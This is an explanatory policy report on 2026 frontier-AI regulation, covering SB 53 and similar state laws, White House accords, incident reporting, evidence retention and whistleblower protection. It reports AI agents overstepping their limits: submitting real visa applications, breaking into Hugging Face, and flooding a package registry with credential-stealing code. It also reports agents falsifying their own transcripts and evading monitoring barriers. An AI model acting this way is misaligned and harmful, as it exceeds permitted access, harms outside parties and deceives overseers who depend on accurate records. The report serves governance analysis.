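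The framework excludes open-weight models, so a developer could avoid the review by publishing its model's parameters, the only kind of release that nobody can reverse. Smaller and open-source developers still fear that customers will come to prefer closed models that appear to have government approval, according to Fortune (2026), which also reports that only a handful of companies attended the briefing.

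Procurement gives the administration further leverage. Anthropic refused the Pentagon full access to its models because of terms that it believed would permit mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a "supply chain risk", which limited how military agencies and defence contractors could use its products. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth had rejected Anthropic's petition to change the label and that the dispute was heading for a federal court. A developer that did not sell to the government would have less to lose, but most frontier developers want government customers. *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) criticises Order 14409 for relying on this kind of broad executive discretion and bypassing ordinary rulemaking.

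### The September accord

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) agreed to a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the companies promised to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment and to give their oversight staff enough authority to keep models out of systems they should not enter. They also promised to have outside evaluations and to have an independent board committee review their progress.

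Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and announced no means of enforcing it. He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that would deal with misuse of AI. He left out the FTC, the federal agency best placed to act if a company misled customers by breaking such a promise. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters that the accord was "a start". But Trump continues to oppose federal legislation on the subject, and House Speaker Mike Johnson suggested that technical progress had made earlier legislative proposals obsolete.

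The original text had no dates. The White House published some on 3 December, after its AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, met the six companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives the timetable. By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to "aim" to hold a meeting of its independent board committee.

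These dates make the promises easier to check, since an outsider can find out on 1 January whether Meta has hired an auditor. Meeting them shows much less about safety, because the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and a company could meet every December deadline by signing a contract, forming a team and issuing a press release.

### The October reporting demand

The Super Intelligence Force, named for the administration's preferred term for AI, was days old when it faced its first incident. In early October, Anthropic told the State Department that a model had filed 20 visa applications on the department's real website during tests. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the model was supposed to complete a practice form. When that form failed to load, the model found and submitted the real one. The State Department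 processed none of the applications.

On 9 October the task force declared that AI companies must disclose such incidents and repair any harm. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) cites an Axios report that the task force called this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step. The statement specified no penalties or means of enforcement.

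An executive order that calls a duty mandatory does not make it binding unless Congress or the Constitution gives the president authority to impose it, which Truman lacked when he seized the steel mills. Federal law punishes a company that lies to a government agency, but generally not one that stays silent when no law requires it to speak. A developer that hid an incident would risk losing contracts or receiving a letter restricting its exports, but it would not be fined for staying silent unless some other law, such as California's, required a report.

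The steps that followed were also weaker than the announcement, which had given developers a duty to report but no procedure for doing so. At its first formal meeting, the task force asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a reporting process. The next day, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA published guidance on incidents during training and testing, which set out a procedure but described its practices as voluntary.

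### How companies kept earlier promises

Sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House between July 2023 and July 2024, on subjects such as testing, security and labelling of AI-made content. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored each company's public disclosures against a detailed rubric based on these commitments. The average score was just over 50%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. On the commitment to protect model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

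A zero in that study could mean that a company had done nothing or that it had not disclosed what it did, and companies have good reason to keep some security measures secret. The scores are therefore better evidence of how accountable companies were than of how they behaved. OpenAI received the highest score, but the events of July 2026 still happened.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a partly different group of sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. More joined later. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries where failures can kill people. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on each criterion would have scored 52%. The frameworks were therefore inadequate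 even if companies followed them fully. Most, for example, set no numerical limit on acceptable risk, so no auditor could find that a company had exceeded it.

### Speed and its price

Officials can act faster through informal methods than through a statute. The Commerce Department blocked two models in an afternoon, and officials produced incident guidance about a week after Anthropic's disclosure, whereas most of the SAFE AI Act's duties would not apply until 18 months after enactment. Officials can also adjust informal terms as they learn. They restored selected organisations' access to Mythos 5 after two weeks, and they could add dates to the September accord without amending a statute.

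Companies may share more when they are not preparing to fight a regulator. Anthropic reported the visa applications before the October demand. Frazier and Rozenshtein argue that early access lets experts find and patch flaws before attackers can use a new model, and they consider this worth the delay. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the September accord as a path to self-regulation but finds that it leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered.

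The same discretion allows unequal treatment. Just Security found no clear reason why the government had singled out Anthropic, and noted speculation that the earlier quarrel with the Pentagon had played a part. Conner concedes that another administration might also have acted against Mythos, but he worries that secrecy makes a legitimate intervention impossible to distinguish from a punishment. Axios' *AI+ Government* calls the overall result a "shadow AI policy", which shapes the industry without published rules. Developers cannot plan for such a policy, and a new president could drop it as quickly as Trump dropped Biden's order.

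Frank incident reports also carry legal risk for companies. Hoefer warns that they record what engineers knew and when, which is what a plaintiff or prosecutor wants. A task force cannot limit the use of such reports in court, as Congress could, so a developer has to weigh the government's goodwill against the risk of giving evidence to people who may sue it.

The government's legal position is also weak in places. Legion LegalTech, a company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued to overturn the June order, arguing that it exceeded the Commerce Department's powers. Its case is difficult because the export statute exempts the department from most of the usual rules on judicial review, and courts often dismiss challenges to orders that the government has already withdrawn. But if a court decided that using a model remotely is not an export, the administration would lose the power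 that made its voluntary review persuasive. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided that Congress creates a transparent process grounded in technical facts.

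## Duties to publish a safety plan and follow it

The companies that promised in Seoul to publish safety frameworks remained free to rewrite or ignore them. California partly restricted that freedom with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. Since 1 January 2026, the state's attorney general has been able to seek fines from large developers that break their own frameworks.

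SB 53 is a cut-down successor to SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, legislators left out several of the older bill's most disputed provisions, including a requirement that developers be able to shut their models down completely. SB 53 requires developers to write a safety plan but lets them decide most of what goes into it.

### What SB 53 requires

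The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers anyone who trains, or starts to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (further training by trial and reward). The law would therefore cover a developer that used 8 × 10^25 operations for the original training and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, a total of 1.1 × 10^26.

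SB 53 requires only large frontier developers to publish a framework, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The revenue need not come from AI, and the company need not sell its model to anyone. The duty therefore covers a large company that uses its frontier model only internally, though the AI Kill Switch Act would exempt such a company. The duty does not cover a laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but little revenue.

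The framework deals with catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. The developer has to describe how it approaches ten matters:

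- using national, international and industry standards
- setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and testing models against them
- applying safeguards when a model reaches a threshold
- reviewing those safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company
- using outsiders to assess risks and safeguards
- updating the framework
- protecting unreleased model weights from theft or tampering
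- identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
- making sure that staff carry out the framework
- managing risks from internal use, including a model's evasion of oversight.

The developer must review the framework at least once a year. It may change the framework at any time, but must publish any material change, and the reason for it, within 30 days. No official has to approve the framework or any changes to it.

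A developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report gives basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, the role of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under the framework. Most already publish a system card, a technical document that accompanies a new model, and SB 53 lets them put the required information there.

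Internal deployment does not trigger a transparency report under SB 53, so OpenAI did not owe one for the unreleased prototype that broke into Hugging Face. Instead, a large developer must send the California Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The office may share these summaries only with staff who need them, and the public cannot obtain them under the state's records law.

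SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about compliance with the framework. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable in the circumstances. Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets or security, but they must explain the redactions and keep the full version for five years. Other parts of the law cover incident reports and whistleblowers.

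### From promise to legal duty

The penalty clause makes these promises legally binding. A large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek in court.

Before 2026, a state that wanted to punish a developer for breaking a safety promise usually had to show that the promise had been misleading. Under SB 53, it has to prove only that the developer did not follow its own framework, even if nobody was harmed or deceived. For example, a framework might require staff to suspend a series of tests whenever an agent takes control of an internal system. Restarting the tests early, as OpenAI restarted its evaluations on 7 July, would then be a violation even if the agents did no further damage.

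SB 53 requires smaller companies that train frontier models to publish a basic transparency report and avoid false statements, but its penalty clause applies only to large developers.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature first passed a stricter bill that would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Gluck (2026) explains in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act only after negotiating amendments that brought it closer to California's SB 53. The New York State Senate's amended *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) copy California's compute and revenue thresholds and its definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word.

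| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2028 |
| Required description | How the developer "approaches" ten matters | "In detail", how it "handles" the same ten | How it "approaches" the same ten |
| Registration with the state | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year from 2028 |
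| Agency receiving summaries | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
| Who can sue over the framework | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |

The most important difference is New York's rulemaking power. Its new office can write regulations to carry out the RAISE Act and consider additional reporting or publication requirements, so it could specify how much detail a framework needs. An earlier version of SB 53 would have given California's attorney general a rulemaking power, but the Future of Privacy Forum reports that the final version replaced it with annual recommendations to the legislature from the Department of Technology.

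New York and Illinois also charge large developers fees to cover the cost of the states' programmes, which should make it easier to hire staff. SB 53 has no such fee. Illinois requires large developers to publish their risk summaries in a machine-readable format, so that their claims about their models are easier to verify. It is also the first state to require outside audits, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

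One framework can satisfy all three states' laws, although a developer could write a separate one for each. Latham & Watkins expect existing compliance programmes to need only modest adjustments for Illinois. Few developers could afford to leave all three states. Legislators put the states' combined share of the US AI market at roughly 40%, as Dougherty (2026) reported when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315.

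### A vague promise and a measurable one

Because developers write their own frameworks, they also decide how easy those frameworks are to break. Consider two invented clauses about hacking:

- **Vague:** "Before releasing a model with advanced cyber capabilities, we will apply safeguards appropriate to the risk."
- **Measurable:** "Before releasing a model that solves at least half of our 200 cyber test tasks, we will have an outside team attack its safeguards for 300 hours."

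Suppose the developer releases a model that solved 120 of the 200 tasks, after an outside team had spent only 90 hours attacking its safeguards. Violations of SB 53 are civil, so the attorney general only has to show that a breach was more likely than not.

Under the measurable clause, the state would need the test results, the outside team's time records and the release date. The model solved 60% of the tasks, above the threshold, and the team fell 210 hours short. The developer could dispute the records, but little else.

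The state would need much more evidence to prove a breach of the vague clause. It would have to persuade a court that the model's capabilities were "advanced", establish which safeguards were "appropriate" and show that the developer's fell short. Each side would call experts. The state would have a better chance if every other developer spent 300 hours on such tests, but the industry has few settled standards of this kind.

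A measurable clause is easier to enforce, but it does not guarantee a safer model. Before the release, the developer could raise the threshold from half the tasks to two-thirds, so that a score of 60% would no longer trigger the outside testing. SB 53 would require the developer to publish and justify the change within 30 days, which could be after the model was on sale.

SB 53 therefore gives a cautious company lawyer a reason to remove numbers from the framework. The attorney general has one way to resist this, because failing to publish a compliant framework is also a violation. A framework that never explained how the developer set its capability thresholds would probably not comply. One that explained this in general terms might comply, especially outside New York, whose law demands detail.

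### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

About five weeks after SB 53 took effect, a dispute arose over the wording of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Sam Altman called the company's first to reach the framework's "high" risk level for cybersecurity. The framework bars releasing such a model until safeguards are in place, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI said its safeguards included safety training, automated monitoring and restricted access to advanced capabilities.

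The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, alleged that the framework required more than this. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework also called for safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour, such as deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The group found no sign that OpenAI had put these in place before the release.

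OpenAI replied that it had complied with SB 53. It acknowledged that the wording of its safety plan was "ambiguous", but said it had meant to require the extra safeguards only for a model that combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. Its tests and internal experts had found that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it and relied on substitute tests.

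Critics rejected both parts of the answer. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, wrote that the relevant documents did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project pointed out that an older, less capable OpenAI model already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before the release.

A court would first have to decide what the framework meant, and SB 53 has no rule for interpreting an ambiguous one. Judges usually interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, which would favour the state, but an unclear penal law in favour of the accused, which would favour OpenAI. A framework resembles both, because a company writes it but the state can impose fines under it.

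Good faith might not fully protect OpenAI either, because SB 53's good-faith exemption covers false or misleading statements but does not mention failures to follow the framework. If OpenAI honestly misread its framework, it might avoid liability for a false or misleading statement but still be liable for not following the framework. The state could also argue that OpenAI's explanation in the model's safety report materially changed the framework. In that case, OpenAI would have had to publish the revised framework and a justification.

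California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation when Nolan asked in February. In November, the state sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion under unfair-competition and nuisance law. To sue under SB 53's framework duty, its lawyers would have needed to find a specific commitment that OpenAI had broken. The attorneys general of New York and Illinois cannot yet bring such a case because their states' framework duties have not begun.

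### Disclosure as a source of evidence

The main defence of letting developers write their own plans is that legislators do not yet know what to require. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report led by Scott Singer at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, calls this an evidence dilemma. Governments that act too early may lock in rules that do not work, but those that wait may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by requiring companies to disclose how they manage risk and giving public bodies a way to check those disclosures, so that later laws could draw on the results.

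The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. A 2025 statute that specified 300 hours of testing might have been useless by 2026, whereas a developer can update its own framework in a day.

This argument is persuasive for public documents. The Midas Project could compare GPT-5.3-Codex with the Preparedness Framework because OpenAI had published the framework and a report on the model. Legislators can respond to the episode even if no court rules on it, for example by requiring developers to define the terms that trigger their safeguards.

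The argument is weaker for internal deployment, where the summaries of risk are confidential. SB 53 expressly lets officials pass incident and whistleblower reports to the legislature, but it does not mention sharing these summaries. The office's annual public report covers only critical safety incidents. New York's law is better designed for this purpose because it lets its new office share the summaries with other government bodies.

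The Carnegie report acknowledges that further measures should follow SB 53. It recommends that California strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Some of its contributors have since moved into jobs where they may have to apply this advice, including one writer now at the Office of Emergency Services and another at Anthropic.

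The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that "mere transparency is insufficient" when companies themselves report growing biological and cyber risks. A developer could disclose that its safeguards were poor, follow its plan exactly and commit no violation.

In August, Fortune (2026) quoted a critic who warned that stricter duties would require teams, monitoring technology and review committees that established companies could afford more easily than new ones. This objection applies much less to the present law, because start-ups below its $500 million revenue threshold don't need a framework.

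### Federal preemption

Congress could override all three state laws. Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law displaces any state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject. SB 53 includes a clause under which it does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it.

A president cannot preempt state law by executive order. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The Commerce Department was to identify laws it considered onerous, including any that forced developers to disclose information in breach of the First Amendment's protection of free speech. States with such laws could lose some federal broadband money. Trump's advisers were also asked to propose legislation that would preempt state rules. The order did not suspend SB 53, which took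 effect three weeks later. To block it, the government would have to persuade a court that the law was unconstitutional or conflicted with an existing federal law.

Members of Congress took up the idea in 2026. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft, proposed preempting state laws for three years. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would have displaced the core of all three state laws. Its revised version would leave stronger state laws in place, as would the MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts. More states may pass such laws, since CSIS lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

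The timing of preemption matters as much as its scope. If the July FRONTIER text had displaced the state laws on the day of enactment, developers could have gone about six months with no detailed state or federal rules on their frameworks while a federal official wrote new ones. Delays or lawsuits over the federal rules would have lengthened the gap.

During such a gap, the frameworks would again be little more than voluntary commitments, and developers could weaken or delete them. State attorneys general could still sue over misleading safety claims if Congress had left their consumer protection laws in place, and the federal government would keep its export controls and voluntary reviews. But no general law would require quarterly summaries of risk from internal use, and a developer that broke a commitment without misleading anyone would usually go unpunished.

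Congress could avoid the gap by keeping state laws in force until the federal rules took effect. State statutes already contain similar provisions. California and New York may let developers follow an equivalent federal rule on incident reporting in place of the state's. Illinois lets a qualifying federal law replace its whole Act, but only if that law also requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those Illinois requires.

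## Incident reporting, evidence and protection for whistleblowers

As of July 2025, only China and the European Union required developers of general-purpose AI to report incidents, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California, New York and Illinois have since passed reporting laws. Published frameworks describe what developers plan to do, so authorities need another way to find out when something has gone wrong.

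### What a reporting law has to specify

A reporting law has to define the event that triggers a report, the deadline, the recipient, the contents, who else may see the report, and what happens next. Developers can lawfully stay silent about serious events if the trigger is too narrow, and officials may receive more reports than they can read if it is too broad. A deadline that runs from discovery gives a developer some reason not to search thoroughly for incidents. Company lawyers will keep a report short if anyone can obtain it.

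The EU duty applies to general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is in this category. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* quotes the duty to report relevant information about serious incidents "without undue delay". A code of practice gives specific deadlines. Companies can sign the code to help show that they comply with the Act, and OpenAI has done so.

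| | California SB 53 | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Event | "Critical safety incident" | "Serious incident" |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for 24-hour reports, a suitable authority such as the police | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
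| Content | Date, reason it qualifies, short description, whether it involved internal use | Chain of events, harm, model involved, response, causes |
| Confidentiality | Exempt from the public records law; yearly anonymised summary | Officials must protect it but may share it with foreign regulators under confidentiality agreements |
| Follow-up | Optional amended report | Updates every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution |

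Under the code, a developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment or a breach of fundamental rights. Each deadline runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved. Developers can meet such short deadlines because the first report can be incomplete. The Act takes the same approach to high-risk AI systems, such as hiring tools, according to Taylor Wessing (2025), a law firm. New York will give developers 72 hours once its law takes effect in January.

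### The July intrusion under California law

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". Behaviour during an evaluation designed to elicit such deception does not count.

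Legislators narrowed some of these categories to incidents that actually cause harm. *SB 53* (2025), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists this among the changes legislators made to satisfy the bill's opponents.

The break-in at Hugging Face does not fit the first three categories. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but nobody died or was injured, and no public estimate of the damage comes near the $1 billion in SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

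The fourth category might apply. Some of the agents falsified their own transcripts, and many got around the barriers OpenAI had put between them. OpenAI had designed the evaluation to measure hacking, so the state could argue that it was not designed to elicit deception of OpenAI itself. But the state would also have to show a materially increased risk of a catastrophe, and OpenAI could reply that its agents were only stealing test answers.

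SB 53 requires reports only about frontier models, and the prototype that did most of the damage may not be one. OpenAI has not said whether it trained the prototype with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold for a frontier model. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, raises this problem in *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions*. It expects models below the threshold to soon be more capable than today's frontier models, and recommends that frontier developers report incidents involving any of their general-purpose models.

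LawAI also wants California to define incidents by events that a developer can observe, such as a model getting around its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack, whether or not anyone is harmed. Developers would have to report near misses too. Governor Newsom has ordered state agencies to recommend a new definition that covers incidents like the one at Hugging Face, so California may eventually adopt a definition similar to LawAI's.

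### The July intrusion under EU law

OpenAI reported the intrusion to the AI Office. But Herbosch and Bastians (2026) argue in their Lawfare article, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, that the duty to do so depended on a generous reading of the law and some luck with the timing.

Legislators wrote the Act's definition of a serious incident for AI systems with a specific purpose, and did not adapt it when they added rules on general-purpose models. The definition lists death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights obligations, and "serious harm to property or the environment". In Herbosch's view, only harm to property plausibly fits the intrusion, and "property" here seems to mean physical objects. The agents damaged no physical objects, so on a literal reading OpenAI did not have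 to report the intrusion.

The European Commission's guidelines avoid this result by adding "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure". Their examples include "(self-)exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of a secure environment. Herbosch infers that the model can be the attacker as well as the target, though "breaches related to the model" could otherwise mean only attacks against it. The code of practice supports his reading, because it covers cases in which the involvement of a developer's model "directly or indirectly" led to a breach.

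Neither document binds a court. The Commission is the only enforcer of these rules, so developers have good reason to follow its interpretation. But if the Commission fined a developer for not reporting a cyberattack, the developer could argue that the Act's own definition gave it no fair warning.

The timing matters because the Act essentially applies only to models on the EU market. OpenAI never intended to release the prototype, but it released the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 9 July, two days before the break-in at Hugging Face began. Herbosch treats Sol as the more natural trigger for the reporting duty. Once Sol's involvement made the incident reportable, a report with the "relevant information" had to include the prototype too. If OpenAI had launched Sol a week later, neither model would have been on the market during the break-in. Some scholars argue that developers must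 follow the Act while building any model they plan to sell in the EU, but no court has settled the question.

Similar events may therefore go unreported if they involve only internal models. The wording is also unclear about near misses and about loss of control without a cyberattack. OpenAI did not report at least one incident in 2026 to the AI Office. In May, its agents flooded the public package registry for Ruby, a programming language, with hundreds of new packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI has also not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

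The definition in the voluntary American guidance published in October fits the July events much better. Hoefer explains that it covers an agent's significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, even if they affect nobody outside the company. It excludes actions directed by an outside attacker, for example through instructions hidden in a web page that the agent reads.

### When the clock would have started

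If a law had required OpenAI to report its agents' takeover of the package software, which it discovered on 5 July, a 15-day deadline would have expired on 20 July, a week after the break-in at Hugging Face ended. New York's 72-hour deadline would have expired on 8 July, the day the agents got back online, and the code's five-day one on 10 July, the day before the break-in began. Even a prompt report would have helped only if an official had understood it quickly and had been able to stop the evaluations or warn likely victims.

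Strict deadlines are also of little use if developers detect incidents late. An Anthropic model under test sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October, so it could have met a 15-day deadline counted from discovery. LawAI proposes requiring developers to maintain reasonable detection procedures, so that they cannot avoid reporting by failing to look for incidents.

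### Keeping the evidence

Even when a state law requires a report, officials may learn little from it. LaRoche (2026) observes in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that the California, New York and Illinois laws do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence a developer must keep. A developer could send California a few accurate sentences about an incident and then delete the underlying records on its normal schedule. SB 53's five-year retention rule covers the documents developers publish, not their incident records.

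To reconstruct an incident like the one in July, investigators would need at least:

- **logs** of network connections, commands and credentials, with reliable times, to establish which systems the agents reached
- **the exact model version**, including its weights, settings and active safeguards, to test whether it behaves the same way again
- **prompts** and other material the model read, to tell an uninstructed action from an instruction that someone gave or planted
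- **agent records**, such as written reasoning, tool use and messages between agents, to show how the plan developed
- **staff records** of alerts and decisions, to show who knew what before the evaluations restarted.

The agents' own records are not enough, because some agents falsified their transcripts. Investigators need logs that agents cannot edit, and ideally a second set kept by another party, such as the one Hugging Face kept in July.

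Deleting evidence harms an investigation in different ways, depending on what is lost. Without the exact weights, investigators cannot test the model that caused the incident, and a newer version may behave differently. Even the same model may not repeat its actions, because its output usually involves some randomness. If the prompts are gone, a developer could blame an outside attacker and nobody could disprove it. Without staff records, prosecutors would struggle to show that anyone was reckless.

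Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime punishable by up to 20 years in prison. In civil cases, a company generally has to preserve evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. Routine deletion before then is usually lawful. If a company in federal court loses electronic records that it should have kept, the judge can order measures to repair the harm to the other side, but can tell jurors to presume that the records were unfavourable only after finding that the company meant to deprive its opponent of them.

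How long developers keep logs matters because AI incidents often come to light late. OpenAI staff first noticed agents leaving one another messages in late May and traced the Hugging Face break-in to the company on 20 July. A developer that deleted its logs after 30 days would by then have lost all those from before 20 June, including records of the first warning signs. A subpoena like Alabama's can demand every document about an incident, but a developer cannot produce logs it has already deleted.

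EU law is stricter. The code of practice requires developers to keep incident documentation for at least five years. After a serious incident, the provider of a high-risk system must investigate, and until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in ways that could affect later analysis of the causes. The American guidance recommends tamper-resistant logs, root-cause analysis and stronger controls before a system resumes operation. OpenAI might have benefited from these measures in early July.

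LawAI recommends that California require developers to preserve evidence for five years. It also recommends letting the Office of Emergency Services compel records and testimony, work with outside experts to examine the systems involved, and publish its findings. A model with one trillion parameters at two bytes each takes up two terabytes, which costs roughly $50 a month to store at ordinary cloud prices. Security and privacy are stronger objections than cost, because every saved copy of the weights could be stolen and prompts may contain personal information.

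### Whistleblowers

Employees may be the only source of information about an incident inside a company, apart from the company itself. OpenAI disclosed publicly that on-call staff had advised continuing the evaluation after an alert in June. If OpenAI had said nothing, a regulator could have learned this only from someone who worked there.

SB 53 protects "covered employees", meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has violated SB 53. The employee can report this to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate the problem. SB 53 does not protect disclosures to journalists.

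A developer may not retaliate against a covered employee for such a disclosure. If it does, the employee can sue and seek an injunction, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The employee must first show that the disclosure contributed to the retaliation. The developer must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. An employee who wins can also recover legal fees. This protection is the only part of SB 53 that private individuals can enforce.

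Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. This would help someone who is worried about a test but does not want to go to the government.

An engineer who had objected to restarting OpenAI's evaluations on 7 July would probably count as a covered employee if they belonged to the incident-response team, but might not if they only maintained the package software. They would also need reasonable grounds to fear a catastrophe, but the agents had so far only taken over a company system. An older California law protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe is a violation of law, but restarting a dangerous test may not break any law.

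An engineer working for an outside contractor would have even less protection. An earlier version of SB 53 covered contractors, but legislators removed them as one of several concessions to opponents. Developers often use outside specialists to attack their models before release, and these specialists may see the most alarming behaviour. They also depend on the developer for future work, so the developer can retaliate by not renewing a contract.

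The EU gives contractors more protection. Since August 2026, its general whistleblower directive has applied to violations of the AI Act, and it covers self-employed people and the staff of contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. In the US, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025, would cover independent contractors nationwide.

### Punishing incidents without discouraging reports

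The legal risk of a frank report can make silence cheaper for a developer. Suppose a report would lead to $10 million in penalties, and officials would otherwise have a 10% chance of learning about the incident. SB 53 adds a penalty of up to $1 million when a large developer fails to make a required report. Even with the maximum penalty, the expected cost of silence would be 10% of $11 million, or $1.1 million, compared with $10 million for reporting. Silence would stay cheaper unless the chance of discovery rose above about 91%.

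Legislators can change this calculation by increasing the penalty for concealment, making discovery more likely or reducing the cost of reporting. In the example, a $90 million penalty for concealment would make the two choices equally expensive. Protecting more whistleblowers would raise the chance of discovery.

In October, the White House's AI task force warned developers that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). At a meeting on 12 November, task force officials took a softer approach, recommending that agencies ease liability to encourage companies to report major incidents (Eastland, 2026, *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*). An anonymous official said that existing thresholds for regulatory action over cyber incidents might be outdated and might discourage companies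 from sharing important information. The task force asked agencies to limit liability for at least 12 months.

A government spokesperson described the meeting somewhat differently, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026). In that account, the companies that might report without fear of legal consequences are operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy suppliers. For AI developers, the statement mentioned only progress on reporting standards, so it is unclear how much protection the administration wants to give a company like OpenAI. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) reports that the talks produced no new rule or legal protection.

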